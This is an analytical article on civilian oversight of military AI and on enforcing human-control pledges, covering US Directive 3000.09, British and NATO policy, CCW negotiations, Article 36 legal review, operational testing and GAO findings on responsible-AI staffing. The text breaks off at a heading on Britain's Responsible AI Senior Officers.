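# Civilian Oversight of Military AI and the Enforcement of Human-Control Pledges

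## Human-control pledges and civilian oversight

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets and steer weapons. Many of their governments have promised that people will remain responsible for decisions to use force. Such a promise is a human-control pledge, whether a government makes it in a public statement, a policy or a law. Civilian oversight is the scrutiny of the armed forces by civilians who can obtain information, judge conduct and bring about consequences. A practical problem in overseeing military AI is how somebody outside a military could know whether it keeps the pledge.

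Civilian overseers may be unable to tell whether a military has kept a pledge of human control, because a decision leaves no physical evidence comparable to the fragments of a banned landmine. Suppose that a missile destroys a building and the ministry announces that an officer approved the strike. A member of parliament or a reporter can study the announcement and photographs of the ruin, but these won't show whether the officer weighed the evidence for ten minutes or pressed a key as soon as the coordinates came up. The officer may have approved only an area within which the missile's software picked the target. The unit holds whatever records exist, and its superiors can usually classify them.

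### Who selects the target

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, essentially defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) The International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same definition, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). States took longer to settle on a wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that international forums had no agreed definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, offered one on the understanding that no part of the text was settled until all of it was. States agreed on the basic elements only in September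 2026.

A decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets or actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces already use such systems on a large scale. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and assemble strike packages. Such systems can shape a whole campaign even if no weapon is autonomous.

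The human role also varies. An operator may have to approve each attack before it happens, which military writers call "human in the loop". With a human "on the loop", the weapon can attack without approval while an operator watches and can stop it, though an operator with only two seconds to react is supervising in name only. In a third arrangement, a commander sets limits in advance, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and nobody intervenes after launch. Outlook India cautions that these labels are not agreed legal classes, and that the actual degree of control depends on the weapon's design, how it is deployed and whether an operator has a chance to step in.

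A strike in Ukraine shows that it can be unclear whether a person or a machine selected a target. On 6 July 2026 a drone, reportedly Russian, killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Outlook India, found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that AI on board then picked out a specific object, probably the propane tanks. Experts who examined the wreckage identified a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition. A person selected the target if it was the gas station, but not if it was the tanks. A government could therefore claim human control by calling the station the target, and investigators could not disprove that claim from the wreckage alone.

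American definitions leave a similar opening. The U.S. Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage" individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The classification therefore depends largely on how the weapon is meant to be used. Homing missiles that lock on after launch can qualify because crews follow procedures that make the chosen target likely to be the only one in view when the seeker switches on. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but go into service as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". An inspector could learn what such a weapon can do by taking it apart, but would need the manuals, training records and orders to determine its class.

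When software only supports decisions, a person is always formally involved, so a promise of human involvement is formally kept even if the operator accepts almost everything the software proposes. People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, which is known as automation bias. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", which on a plain reading leaves out a program that ranks targets on a headquarters screen. The department's general AI principles and the law of war still apply to that program.

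### What the pledges promise

The American pledge has the most detailed text behind it. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires the department to build its weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This governs how weapons are designed and does not require anyone to approve each attack. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon allows for attacks that nobody approves individually. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a defence official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If "in the loop" means approving each engagement, the official described a stricter rule than the directive contains.

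In *Ambitious, safe, responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence insisted on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry's *JSP 936*, a November 2024 directive on AI in defence, bases the policy on the more demanding standard of "meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. Many states and campaigners prefer this standard. It requires a person to understand a use of force and be able to affect it, but its exact content remains in dispute.

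NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility, as quoted by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. The declaration covers military AI in general and calls for its use within a responsible human chain of command, senior oversight of high-consequence systems, and training that guards against automation bias.

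In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the CCW expert group's draft. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), read out for 39 treaty parties and three observers, notes "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Cove describes the statement as a call for "meaningful human control", but those words do not appear in it. Many states do want meaningful human control in a binding instrument, as UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS* confirms, but the 42 settled on a looser formula that more of them could accept. France and Germany joined the statement, but the United Kingdom did not. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* criticises its absence because it has repeatedly named this forum as the one it prefers.

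| Pledge | Standard | Whom it binds | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The Department of Defense, as internal policy | Fielding a weapon whose design leaves no room for such judgment, or skipping a required approval |
| British policy (2022) and JSP 936 (2024) | "Meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement" | The Ministry of Defence, as internal policy | A weapon that selects and attacks targets with no human involvement at any stage; anything less is arguable |
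| NATO principles (2021, revised 2024) | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care"; clear human responsibility | The allies, politically | A use of AI for which no person answers |
| Political Declaration (2023) | A responsible human chain of command; senior oversight; training | Endorsing states, politically | Use outside any chain of command, or a high-consequence system without senior oversight |
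| Joint statement of 42 states (2025) | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Nobody: it is a negotiating position | No military conduct could breach it |

None of these texts is a treaty or a statute. The law of war already binds armed forces, and it prohibits attacks aimed at civilians, whoever or whatever picked the target. A human-control pledge adds a commitment about how the decision is made, but that commitment has no legal force. In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which the talks take place, agreed to spend two years developing an instrument and left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

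The internal policies are also narrow in scope. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, notes that the American directive does not cover the police, border agencies or the CIA, which has taken an active part in armed drone operations abroad. A government can also change internal policy without outside approval. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered an update of the directive. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards would accompany any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. The pledge does not oblige the department to keep the old wording while it considers an answer.

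"Meaningful human control" sounds stricter than the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the American policy has more binding force because its directive requires named officials to sign off before certain weapons go into development or service. An official who skipped that step would breach the directive, and an auditor could prove it from the paperwork. Proving that a level of judgment was not "appropriate" would be harder, because somebody would first have to decide what the appropriate level was.

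One serious argument for vague wording is that a ship's crew under attack by a dozen missiles cannot approve each interception, so a rule strict enough for a strike on an apartment block would leave the ship unable to defend itself. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that it cannot list acceptable and unacceptable concepts because a concept may succeed or fail through choices made at any point in a system's life. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver safely, but thinks it "much more likely" that a concept could succeed if its makers follow the prescribed process. This is a reasonable approach to engineering, but as a pledge it gives outsiders very little to hold the ministry to, because the ministry can defend any result by pointing to the context, which it also judges.

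A standard for human control can be more precise than a vague phrase without becoming a rigid list. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the American standard has lacked a clear definition, and a Senate bill of 2026 would define it by requiring that operators be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end an engagement, that manual control remain possible, and that the system keep records of target selection data and logic. An inspector can check a particular weapon for each of these, but it is harder to check whether the people involved used their opportunity to exercise control.

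### Civilian control and the military as agent

Civilian control is the authority of elected and appointed civilians to direct the armed forces. A minister exercises it by ordering the military to put a person in every strike decision. Oversight lets the minister find out whether the military obeyed, and lets a legislature or court find out whether the minister gave the order. A pledge can lapse even when civilian control is intact. For example, the June 2026 order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 came from the president, the most senior civilian in the chain of command.

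The debate over how closely civilians should supervise the military is old. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), Samuel Huntington argued that civilians should decide whether to fight and for what ends, while officers, as a profession with its own expertise and sense of duty, should decide how to fight. In return for this autonomy, officers stay out of politics. Huntington called this "objective" control, in contrast to "subjective" control, in which a civilian group secures the military's loyalty by reshaping it to resemble the group. On his view, the handling of a target is well within the officer's field, and a legislator who demands the log of each approval is interfering in the officer's work.

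AI challenges that bargain because civilians are supposed to defer to officers for their trained judgment. If a program supplies the judgment and the officer cannot explain how, civilians who defer to the officer are deferring to the program. A follower of Huntington could reply that gunners relied on fire-control computers long before machine learning, and that knowing when to trust an instrument is a professional skill. That reply holds to the extent that officers do know when to trust the program, which outsiders cannot test if the profession keeps the evidence to itself.

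*Armed Servants* (2003), by Peter Feaver, treats civilians as a principal who delegates work to an agent, the military, that knows more about the work and may want it done differently. The agent "works" when it does what the principal would want if fully informed, and "shirks" when it follows its own preferences. In this sense, even a hard-working unit is shirking if it hurries through its target reviews to hit more targets. Civilians choose how intrusively to monitor, and officers choose how to behave based on the chance of detection and the likely punishment.

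A unit benefits from breaking a rule when b > p × c, where b is what it gains from the breach, p is the probability that civilians detect it, and c is the penalty if they do. If the gain is worth 10 and the penalty 100, civilians must detect more than one breach in ten to deter it. For human-control pledges, p is probably low because the breach is a person's failure to exercise judgment, which others cannot directly observe.

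Theo Lipsky argued in *War on the Rocks* in 2026 that AI introduces a second agent. In Feaver's terms, civilians delegate to officers they cannot fully observe, and those officers now delegate part of the task to software they cannot fully observe. If civilians rely on officers for their information, they learn of the software's bad recommendations only if officers notice them. For example, if officers notice half of the bad recommendations and civilians learn of half of those, civilians learn of a quarter of the total. An officer can also unintentionally break a human-control pledge by trusting a system that fails in a way nobody has told the unit about.

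The analogy is limited because software has no career to lose and cannot be deterred by the threat of punishment, which is central to Feaver's account. The Department of Defense told NOTUS that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This keeps a person who can be punished, but it does not help that person see what the software did, and it may hold an operator responsible for faults that began with a supplier or a programme office. However, software is easier to examine than an officer, because a tester can run the same scenario through it a thousand times and it can log every step. Whether software makes oversight harder or easier depends largely on who can run those tests and read those logs.

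### What a working check needs

Any check on a human-control pledge has to make a breach more likely to be detected or increase the consequences for the violator. This requires a testable standard, access to information, expertise, independence, and the power to impose a penalty.

A standard is testable when two people with the same facts would usually agree on whether a unit had met it. "Appropriate" control is not testable until someone defines it, for example by requiring that the operator see imagery less than an hour old and be able to cancel until impact. Even a precise rule can be met without serving its purpose. If a rule requires at least thirty seconds per approval, a unit can comply by waiting thirty seconds without reviewing the decision.

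Access for civilian overseers covers records, people and the system itself, including the right to test it. The U.S. Department of Defense calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but it does not promise the same to legislators or judges. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the UN expert group dropped references to explainability and traceability from its final text of September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others had pressed for changes to the draft.

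An overseer who obtains the records must also be able to understand them, which takes expertise in software, targeting practice and law. Suppose a unit reports that its operator "selected enemy tanks" before launch. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definitions, this may not count as human selection, because a specific target group means something like one particular formation of tanks, not a general class of target. A committee that did not know this would accept the report as evidence of human selection.

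An overseer's independence depends on whether the people under examination can harm them. If those people control the overseer's promotion, budget or future access, the overseer has reason to look less hard. Civilian status alone does not make an overseer independent. The under secretaries who approve autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 are civilians, but they serve the same defence secretary who wants the weapons in service.

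Finally, somebody must be able to impose consequences for a breach by blocking a weapon, suspending its use, withholding money, disciplining a commander or awarding damages. If c is zero in the inequality above, detection deters nobody, however often it happens. Publicity counts as a consequence only when it leads someone with one of these powers to act.

No single body needs all five. Feaver counted the press and outside experts among the "fire alarms" that alert civilian leaders to trouble, and a reporter with no power of their own can prompt a legislature to investigate. Such combinations fail when one body cannot pass what it knows to another. For example, an inspector inside the military may know exactly which reviews were a formality but have no lawful way to tell the committee that controls the money.

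## Approval before use: policy review, legal review and testing

The best time to enforce a human-control pledge is before a weapon enters service, when an official can refuse to approve it and no unit yet depends on it. In the United States, senior officials review certain autonomous weapons, lawyers check whether forces could use a new weapon lawfully, and testers try it under realistic conditions. All of them work for the Department of Defense but answer to different people within it.

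### A weapon's path through Directive 3000.09

Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a ten-kilometre square and attacks any vehicle its software recognises as a missile launcher, without an operator approving each attack. Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Because the Army wants it for attack rather than for defending a base or a ship, senior officials must approve it in addition to the ordinary checks.

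If the Army is unsure whether the rule applies, it can ask the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which only advises. Its members come from the department's policy, research, acquisition, legal, AI and testing offices and from the Joint Staff, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The 2023 revision also gave officials a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions, Breaking Defense reported. According to the Congressional Research Service, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research and engineering under secretary. Any one of these officials can therefore stop the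 drone by withholding approval.

At the first stage, officials review the drone's design. The Army has to show that the drone will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it will break off or ask an operator for instructions. The Army also needs safeguards against failure, a test plan and a preliminary legal review. At the second stage, it must provide evidence that the drone has worked in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which for this weapon would mean decoy launchers and jammed signals. Crews must have training and doctrine that explain what the software can't do, and an interface that trained operators readily understand.

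These officials do not review every system. The directive does not apply to cyber tools, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, or systems that are not weapons. It covers some other weapons but exempts them from the senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming missiles and other objects while an operator supervises, and jammers and similar devices that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects.

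The Army could avoid the review by having an operator pick each launcher from the drone's video. If engineers also remove the autonomous mode, this gives a person a larger role, which is presumably the directive's purpose. But if only the manual forbids that mode, changing one setting would turn the drone into the weapon that needed approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole that the revision had left open. Under a newer law, the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of the U.S. Congress within 30 days of any waiver, giving the rationale, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The deputy secretary does not need the committees' consent, and they may be notified after the weapon has been fielded. Some members of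 Congress also want to put the review itself into law.

Outsiders know very little about how the review works in practice. In 2019, almost seven years after the directive took effect, a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it, according to Human Rights Watch. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified, or perhaps the services had designed and classified their weapons to avoid review; the public record doesn't show which. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the department said it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as largely unforthcoming.

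The text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days, by 3 September. By early December no reliable public report showed that the department had issued the update, so the January 2023 version is the latest known. The secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, but the committees do not have to tell anyone else.

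The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that the policy has never before had a fixed revision cycle. Yearly revision makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but an auditor will have to establish which year's rules a weapon was supposed to meet.

### Software that recommends targets

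Suppose the Army moves the recognition software from the drone to a headquarters. The software sends an officer a ranked list of suspected launchers, the officer approves one, and a crew fires an ordinary guided missile at it. The missile is exempt from senior review because a person selected its target, and the software falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon. Senior officials therefore review neither, even though the software determines which vehicles the officer considers and in what order.

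One reason to leave such programs out is that the directive exists largely to prevent weapons from attacking unintended targets, and here an officer approves each strike. A definition that covered everything used in planning an attack would also include maps and weather forecasts. CSIS nevertheless favours treating the software kill chain, the linked programs that take a target from detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. A workable boundary might be whether the software names a person, object or place to strike, which would include the launcher list but not the weather forecast.

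For now, the check on a targeting program comes mostly from the rules for buying software. The main route is the Software Acquisition Pathway, which the department created to let programme offices deliver software in short cycles. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, asked whether its rules tell an office clearly enough what to do when the software uses AI. They invented two programs and took both through the same planning paperwork. One, called Targeting AI, combines camera images, radar and intelligence reports to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. The comparison let them separate problems specific to AI from vagueness in the rules that affects all military software.

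The study covered five concerns: data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance over the program's life, and human oversight. For each, one of the two researchers looked up what the official documents require. A concern counted as "explicit" if the documents contained a direct mandate, a named role, a trigger for a decision or a specific content requirement. It counted as "partial" if they addressed it too vaguely for offices to act on it consistently, and "absent" if they offered no meaningful guidance.

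For Targeting AI, testing was rated explicit and the other four concerns were rated partial. The department has plenty of guidance on responsible AI, including on accountability and limits on use. But the pathway does not require an oversight plan, and it does not require anyone to verify, before full development begins, that an operator can override the system. The flight planner had less need of such a review, because a mission planner can check a route against fuel, weight and weather. An officer has no similar way to check why a program classified a vehicle as a probable launcher.

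The rating describes documents, not what programme offices do, and an office could write an excellent oversight plan on its own initiative. Lugo and Davis had only one person assign the ratings, the one with defence acquisition experience, so they could not measure whether a second reader would agree. Still, anyone can check the central claim by looking for a mandatory review point in the pathway's instruction. Even the explicit rating for testing depends on separate AI guidance that an office might overlook.

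The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, interviewed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. Officials on four of the ten projects said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets come from a memo, however, and officials treated them as important but not as rules.

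The study used documents collected in November 2025, before a newer software instruction took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes the instruction's rules for programmers who use AI to write code. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and teams must record which models and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Those records could help an investigator trace a fault, but the rules do not cover an officer who acts on a targeting program's recommendations.

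### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". Each state conducts its own reviews, and in Britain lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry them out. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Defense Department policy has required similar reviews since the 1970s. Lawyers in the service that wants the weapon usually conduct them. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, say the duty arguably binds every state as customary law, but other scholars dispute this.

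The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The last question is the hard one for the launcher-hunting drone, because a lawyer would need to know how often the software mistakes a crane or a fuel lorry for a launcher, and in what terrain. The lawyer might then approve the drone for open desert but not for towns. Since the answer depends on training data and the design of the operator's screen, Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* recommends involving lawyers at the design stage. Otherwise, engineers will make some of the legal choices without knowing it.

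A weapon can pass this review and still be used in a way that breaks a human-control pledge, because the law of war has no express rule that a person must approve each attack. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, decision-support systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to generate targets in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of Article 36. They think the problem lies more in how people used the systems, at a speed and volume that made careful checking difficult. A reviewer who examines the software before use won't see how many recommendations an officer has to clear, or how quickly.

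Governments rarely publish the results of their legal reviews of weapons. Article 36 does not require them to, and a review may reveal what a weapon can do and where it fails. Ministries also tend to treat legal advice as confidential. These are decent reasons to withhold the file on a particular drone, but weaker reasons to withhold how many weapons a ministry reviewed in a year, how many it rejected or restricted, and whether it reviewed its targeting software at all.

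Software is harder to review because a system may change after it is approved. An update could raise the drone's overall accuracy from 92% to 95% but make it worse at recognising ambulances, which may weaken the legal case for using it. Directive 3000.09 requires a system to be tested again if the way it operates changes, including through machine learning. According to Just Security, commanders should ensure that "substantially altered systems" get a new legal review where necessary. Somebody has to decide what counts as substantial, and a unit that wants the update has a reason to call it minor. Lugo and Davis found a similar weakness in the buying rules, which set no standard trigger for reauthorising a retrained model, so an office could treat it as an ordinary software update.

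Operators can also start using a system in ways its approval did not cover, without any change to the code. Project Maven, an American program, began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later found that they could use it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a shift calls for a new review, because the lawyers approved a different use. But nobody will order that review unless someone keeps monitoring what the system does. In the Government Accountability Office's survey, three of the ten officials did not know whether their projects would have continuous monitoring after deployment.

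### Operational testing

Lawyers and senior officials both depend on test results. Developmental tests show whether a system meets its technical specification. In operational tests, ordinary troops use the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. For a targeting program, operational tests matter more to a human-control pledge, because only a trial with real operators can show whether they notice the program's mistakes.

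To be 95% confident that the drone attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in a hundred engagements, testers need about 300 independent trials without an error, because a drone with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without one. For an error rate of one in a thousand, they need about 3,000. An update that changes how the software recognises vehicles can make much of this evidence obsolete. Simulation makes it practical to run this many trials, but Assaad and Dorsey caution that it cannot fully reproduce a battlefield, especially one with civilians moving through it.

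The services run most operational tests themselves, through test agencies that answer to the same chiefs who asked for the weapon. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as a check on this testing. The president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. By law the director reports to the defence secretary without needing anyone else's approval of the findings, and also reports to Congress every year. For major programmes the director approves the test plan, and the department may not go beyond limited production until the director has reported on whether the testing was adequate and the weapon effective.

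The testing office is more independent than anyone else in the approval process, but it cannot veto a weapon. The law requires a report but does not require it to be favourable, so the secretary can go ahead with a weapon that performed badly. A check before production also suits missiles better than software, which a unit can copy to every headquarters in an afternoon. The office also needs enough staff to read the test plans and question the results.

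In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. His memorandum described some of the office's work as redundant and not required by statute, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The 2027 budget request then proposed a two-thirds reduction for the office, which Congress can accept or refuse. The argument about duplication has some force, since the services would still run their own trials. But the cuts reduce the office's ability to notice when a service has planned an easy trial or interpreted the results too favorably. The director also sits on the working group for autonomous weapons and will have fewer analysts to support that work.

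### The case for speed

The department's January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by KJZZ, set out to create "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". Its central argument was that moving too slowly is now more dangerous than fielding systems that do not behave exactly as their makers intended. The president's June order adds that earlier administrations held up adoption with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors used AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". On this view, an American delay gives less scrupulous militaries an advantage. The White House also claims that AI can make operations more precise and so spare civilians. If so, delay would also lead to more civilian deaths.

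The same order calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A unit could meet that definition by switching a program off after a strike goes wrong. Companies often take a similar approach, releasing software early and fixing it later. Assaad and Dorsey accept this practice where safety is not at stake but object to it for weapons, because a later fix can't help the people the first version killed.

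Speeding up the senior review under Directive 3000.09 would probably save little time, because there is little evidence that the review causes delay. If no weapon had gone through it by 2019, it had not held up any weapon in its first six years, although the prospect of review may have discouraged some proposals. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense about the 2023 revision thought that it clarified the process without adding major new limits.

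Other approvals take time, and Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September 2026 to shorten them for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials should issue interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and must weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of use. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version in November.

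Most of this is sensible for a weapon that protects a base from small drones, because the target is a machine, the attack may come tomorrow, and one service gains little by repeating another's paperwork. The case for the same schedule is much weaker for a drone that hunts vehicles or a program that ranks buildings for attack. Ten days may be enough to read a complete file, but a review deadline does not shorten the trials needed to complete it. On 30 September Hegseth also ordered work on a new acquisition process for autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. That job gives the office in charge an interest in tests that finish early. Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) notes that the office, which also plans a future command for autonomous warfare, is in a position to influence testing priorities.

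The counter-drone memo also gives officials an incentive to approve requests, because refusing takes more effort and attracts more attention from senior officials. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If an official has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. If someone outside the task force can obtain the signed refusals, an overseer could still use them to see which objections the department later overruled.

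## Internal advocates in the military

An internal advocate is an official inside the military whose job is to press for lawful, safe or humane use of a system. Advocates can stay involved for years, while the officials who approve a weapon may look at it only once or twice before it enters service. An advocate might question a requirement before a supplier starts work on it, or work near the officer who approves strikes. The advocate is paid to urge caution, while most people around that officer are rewarded for fielding systems or hitting targets.

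The military has four kinds of internal advocate. Responsible-AI officers try to get an ethics policy into project plans, and military lawyers advise commanders on particular targets. Civilian-harm specialists study how attacks affect the people nearby. Ethics panels, which often include outsiders, comment on policy. These advocates normally can't stop an attack or a purchase themselves and have to persuade someone who can.

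| Advocate | Who appoints them | What they see | Can they stop a decision? | Who can dismiss them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI officers | The service, agency or office they work for | Project plans, risk assessments and policies | No, but they can raise a problem with senior officials | The same organisation |
| Military lawyers | The president, with Senate consent, for the heads of the American legal corps; the services assign the rest | Target files, intelligence and rules of engagement, often before a strike | No, but a commander who ignores them takes a legal risk | The president for the heads; the services can reassign the rest |
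| Civilian-harm specialists | Military commands and the defence department | Maps of civilian life, strike plans and reports of past harm | No | The command or department, which also controls their budget |
| Ethics panels | The ministry or department they advise | Draft policies and selected case studies | No | The ministry or department |

### Responsible-AI officers in the United States

The American network of responsible-AI officers began as a plan in the U.S. Department of Defense's (2022) *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which promised to "fully staff" a central office with experts in technology, policy and acquisition. Each component of the department, such as a military service or agency, would designate or hire a lead with adequate authority and resources. The leads would report at least once a year on their components' use of AI, including system failures and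 concerns people had raised. If a lead met an obstacle, a council of leads could raise it with a four-star governing body and then, if necessary, with the deputy secretary.

This structure gives a responsible-AI lead access to senior officials but no power to block a project. The plan asked officials only to explore whether the department needed a procedure for checking that combat systems follow its AI ethical principles.

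Four years later the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined how much of the plan the department had carried out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress of 14 October 2026, describes a system in which the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes guidance and the components carry it out with people and money they find themselves. According to Military Times, 29 of the plan's 64 tasks (45%) were still incomplete in April 2026. That figure counts the appointment of a lead the same as a working system for monitoring AI in the field. Officials told GAO that appointing the leads was among the first tasks they finished.

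The central office had filled only three of its ten authorised responsible-AI posts by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured, Military Times reported. The department had 378 reported uses of AI at the time. The components do most of the work, but three people in the central office can't follow many projects closely.

The council meant to connect the leads did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. During the gap, four components had problems that they said collaboration would have helped solve. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) gives two examples from the GAO report: the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan, and the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing as it built its own governance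 system. The council still had no charter to set its duties or how often it met, even though the 2022 plan had called for one. GAO warned that the council could stop meeting again.

GAO surveyed ten AI projects, one from each of ten components. A majority reported taking at least first steps towards setting up oversight and applying the department's six responsible-AI tenets, according to ExecutiveGov. Six respondents said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, KJZZ reported. Six components said that sharing tools and good practice would help them apply the tenets.

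The four officials who said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets may have meant either that a requirement conflicted with the tenets or that none reflected them. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the four officials said no requirements matched the tenets, which suggests the latter. This would still be a serious gap, because a contractor can usually ignore a principle that never became a requirement, but it is different from a team deciding to build something irresponsible.

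Four such answers from ten randomly chosen projects would be consistent with a true share across the department of anywhere from about 12% to 74%. GAO did not choose its projects at random, so even that range may be too narrow. The respondents were also describing projects they worked on, and an official who says a team "identified risks" may be running a more careful project than one who reports none. None of the published answers measures whether the person who receives a recommendation from the software checks it before acting, which is what matters most to a human-control pledge.

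The staffing figures and the council's missed meetings are better evidence, because they describe the whole central office and officials had little reason to make them look worse. They show that the department left its own advocates understaffed while speeding up the work they were supposed to watch. A department short of AI specialists might reasonably send them to build systems first, but this one could not say how short it was. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce, and the recommendation to assign an owner and a timeline for doing so was still open in October 2026.

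The department agreed to write a charter for the council and address the staffing gap. A GAO representative told NPR, the US public radio network, that the department had done neither by 22 October, according to a story carried by KJZZ. GAO's report had also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on earlier recommendations that were still open, including one to spell out which organisation is responsible for what.

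The responsible-AI office has moved down the hierarchy, and the department has changed what it means by responsible AI. Until August 2025 the chief digital and AI officer reported directly to the deputy secretary. The officer now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is responsible for developing new technology. GAO notes that the department's January 2026 strategy also said responsible AI should use models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. There is a case for this, since elected governments may not want a company to decide which lawful operations they can carry out. But an officer hired to promote restraint could now be expected to remove suppliers' restrictions as part of responsible-AI work.

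### Britain's Responsible AI Senior Officers

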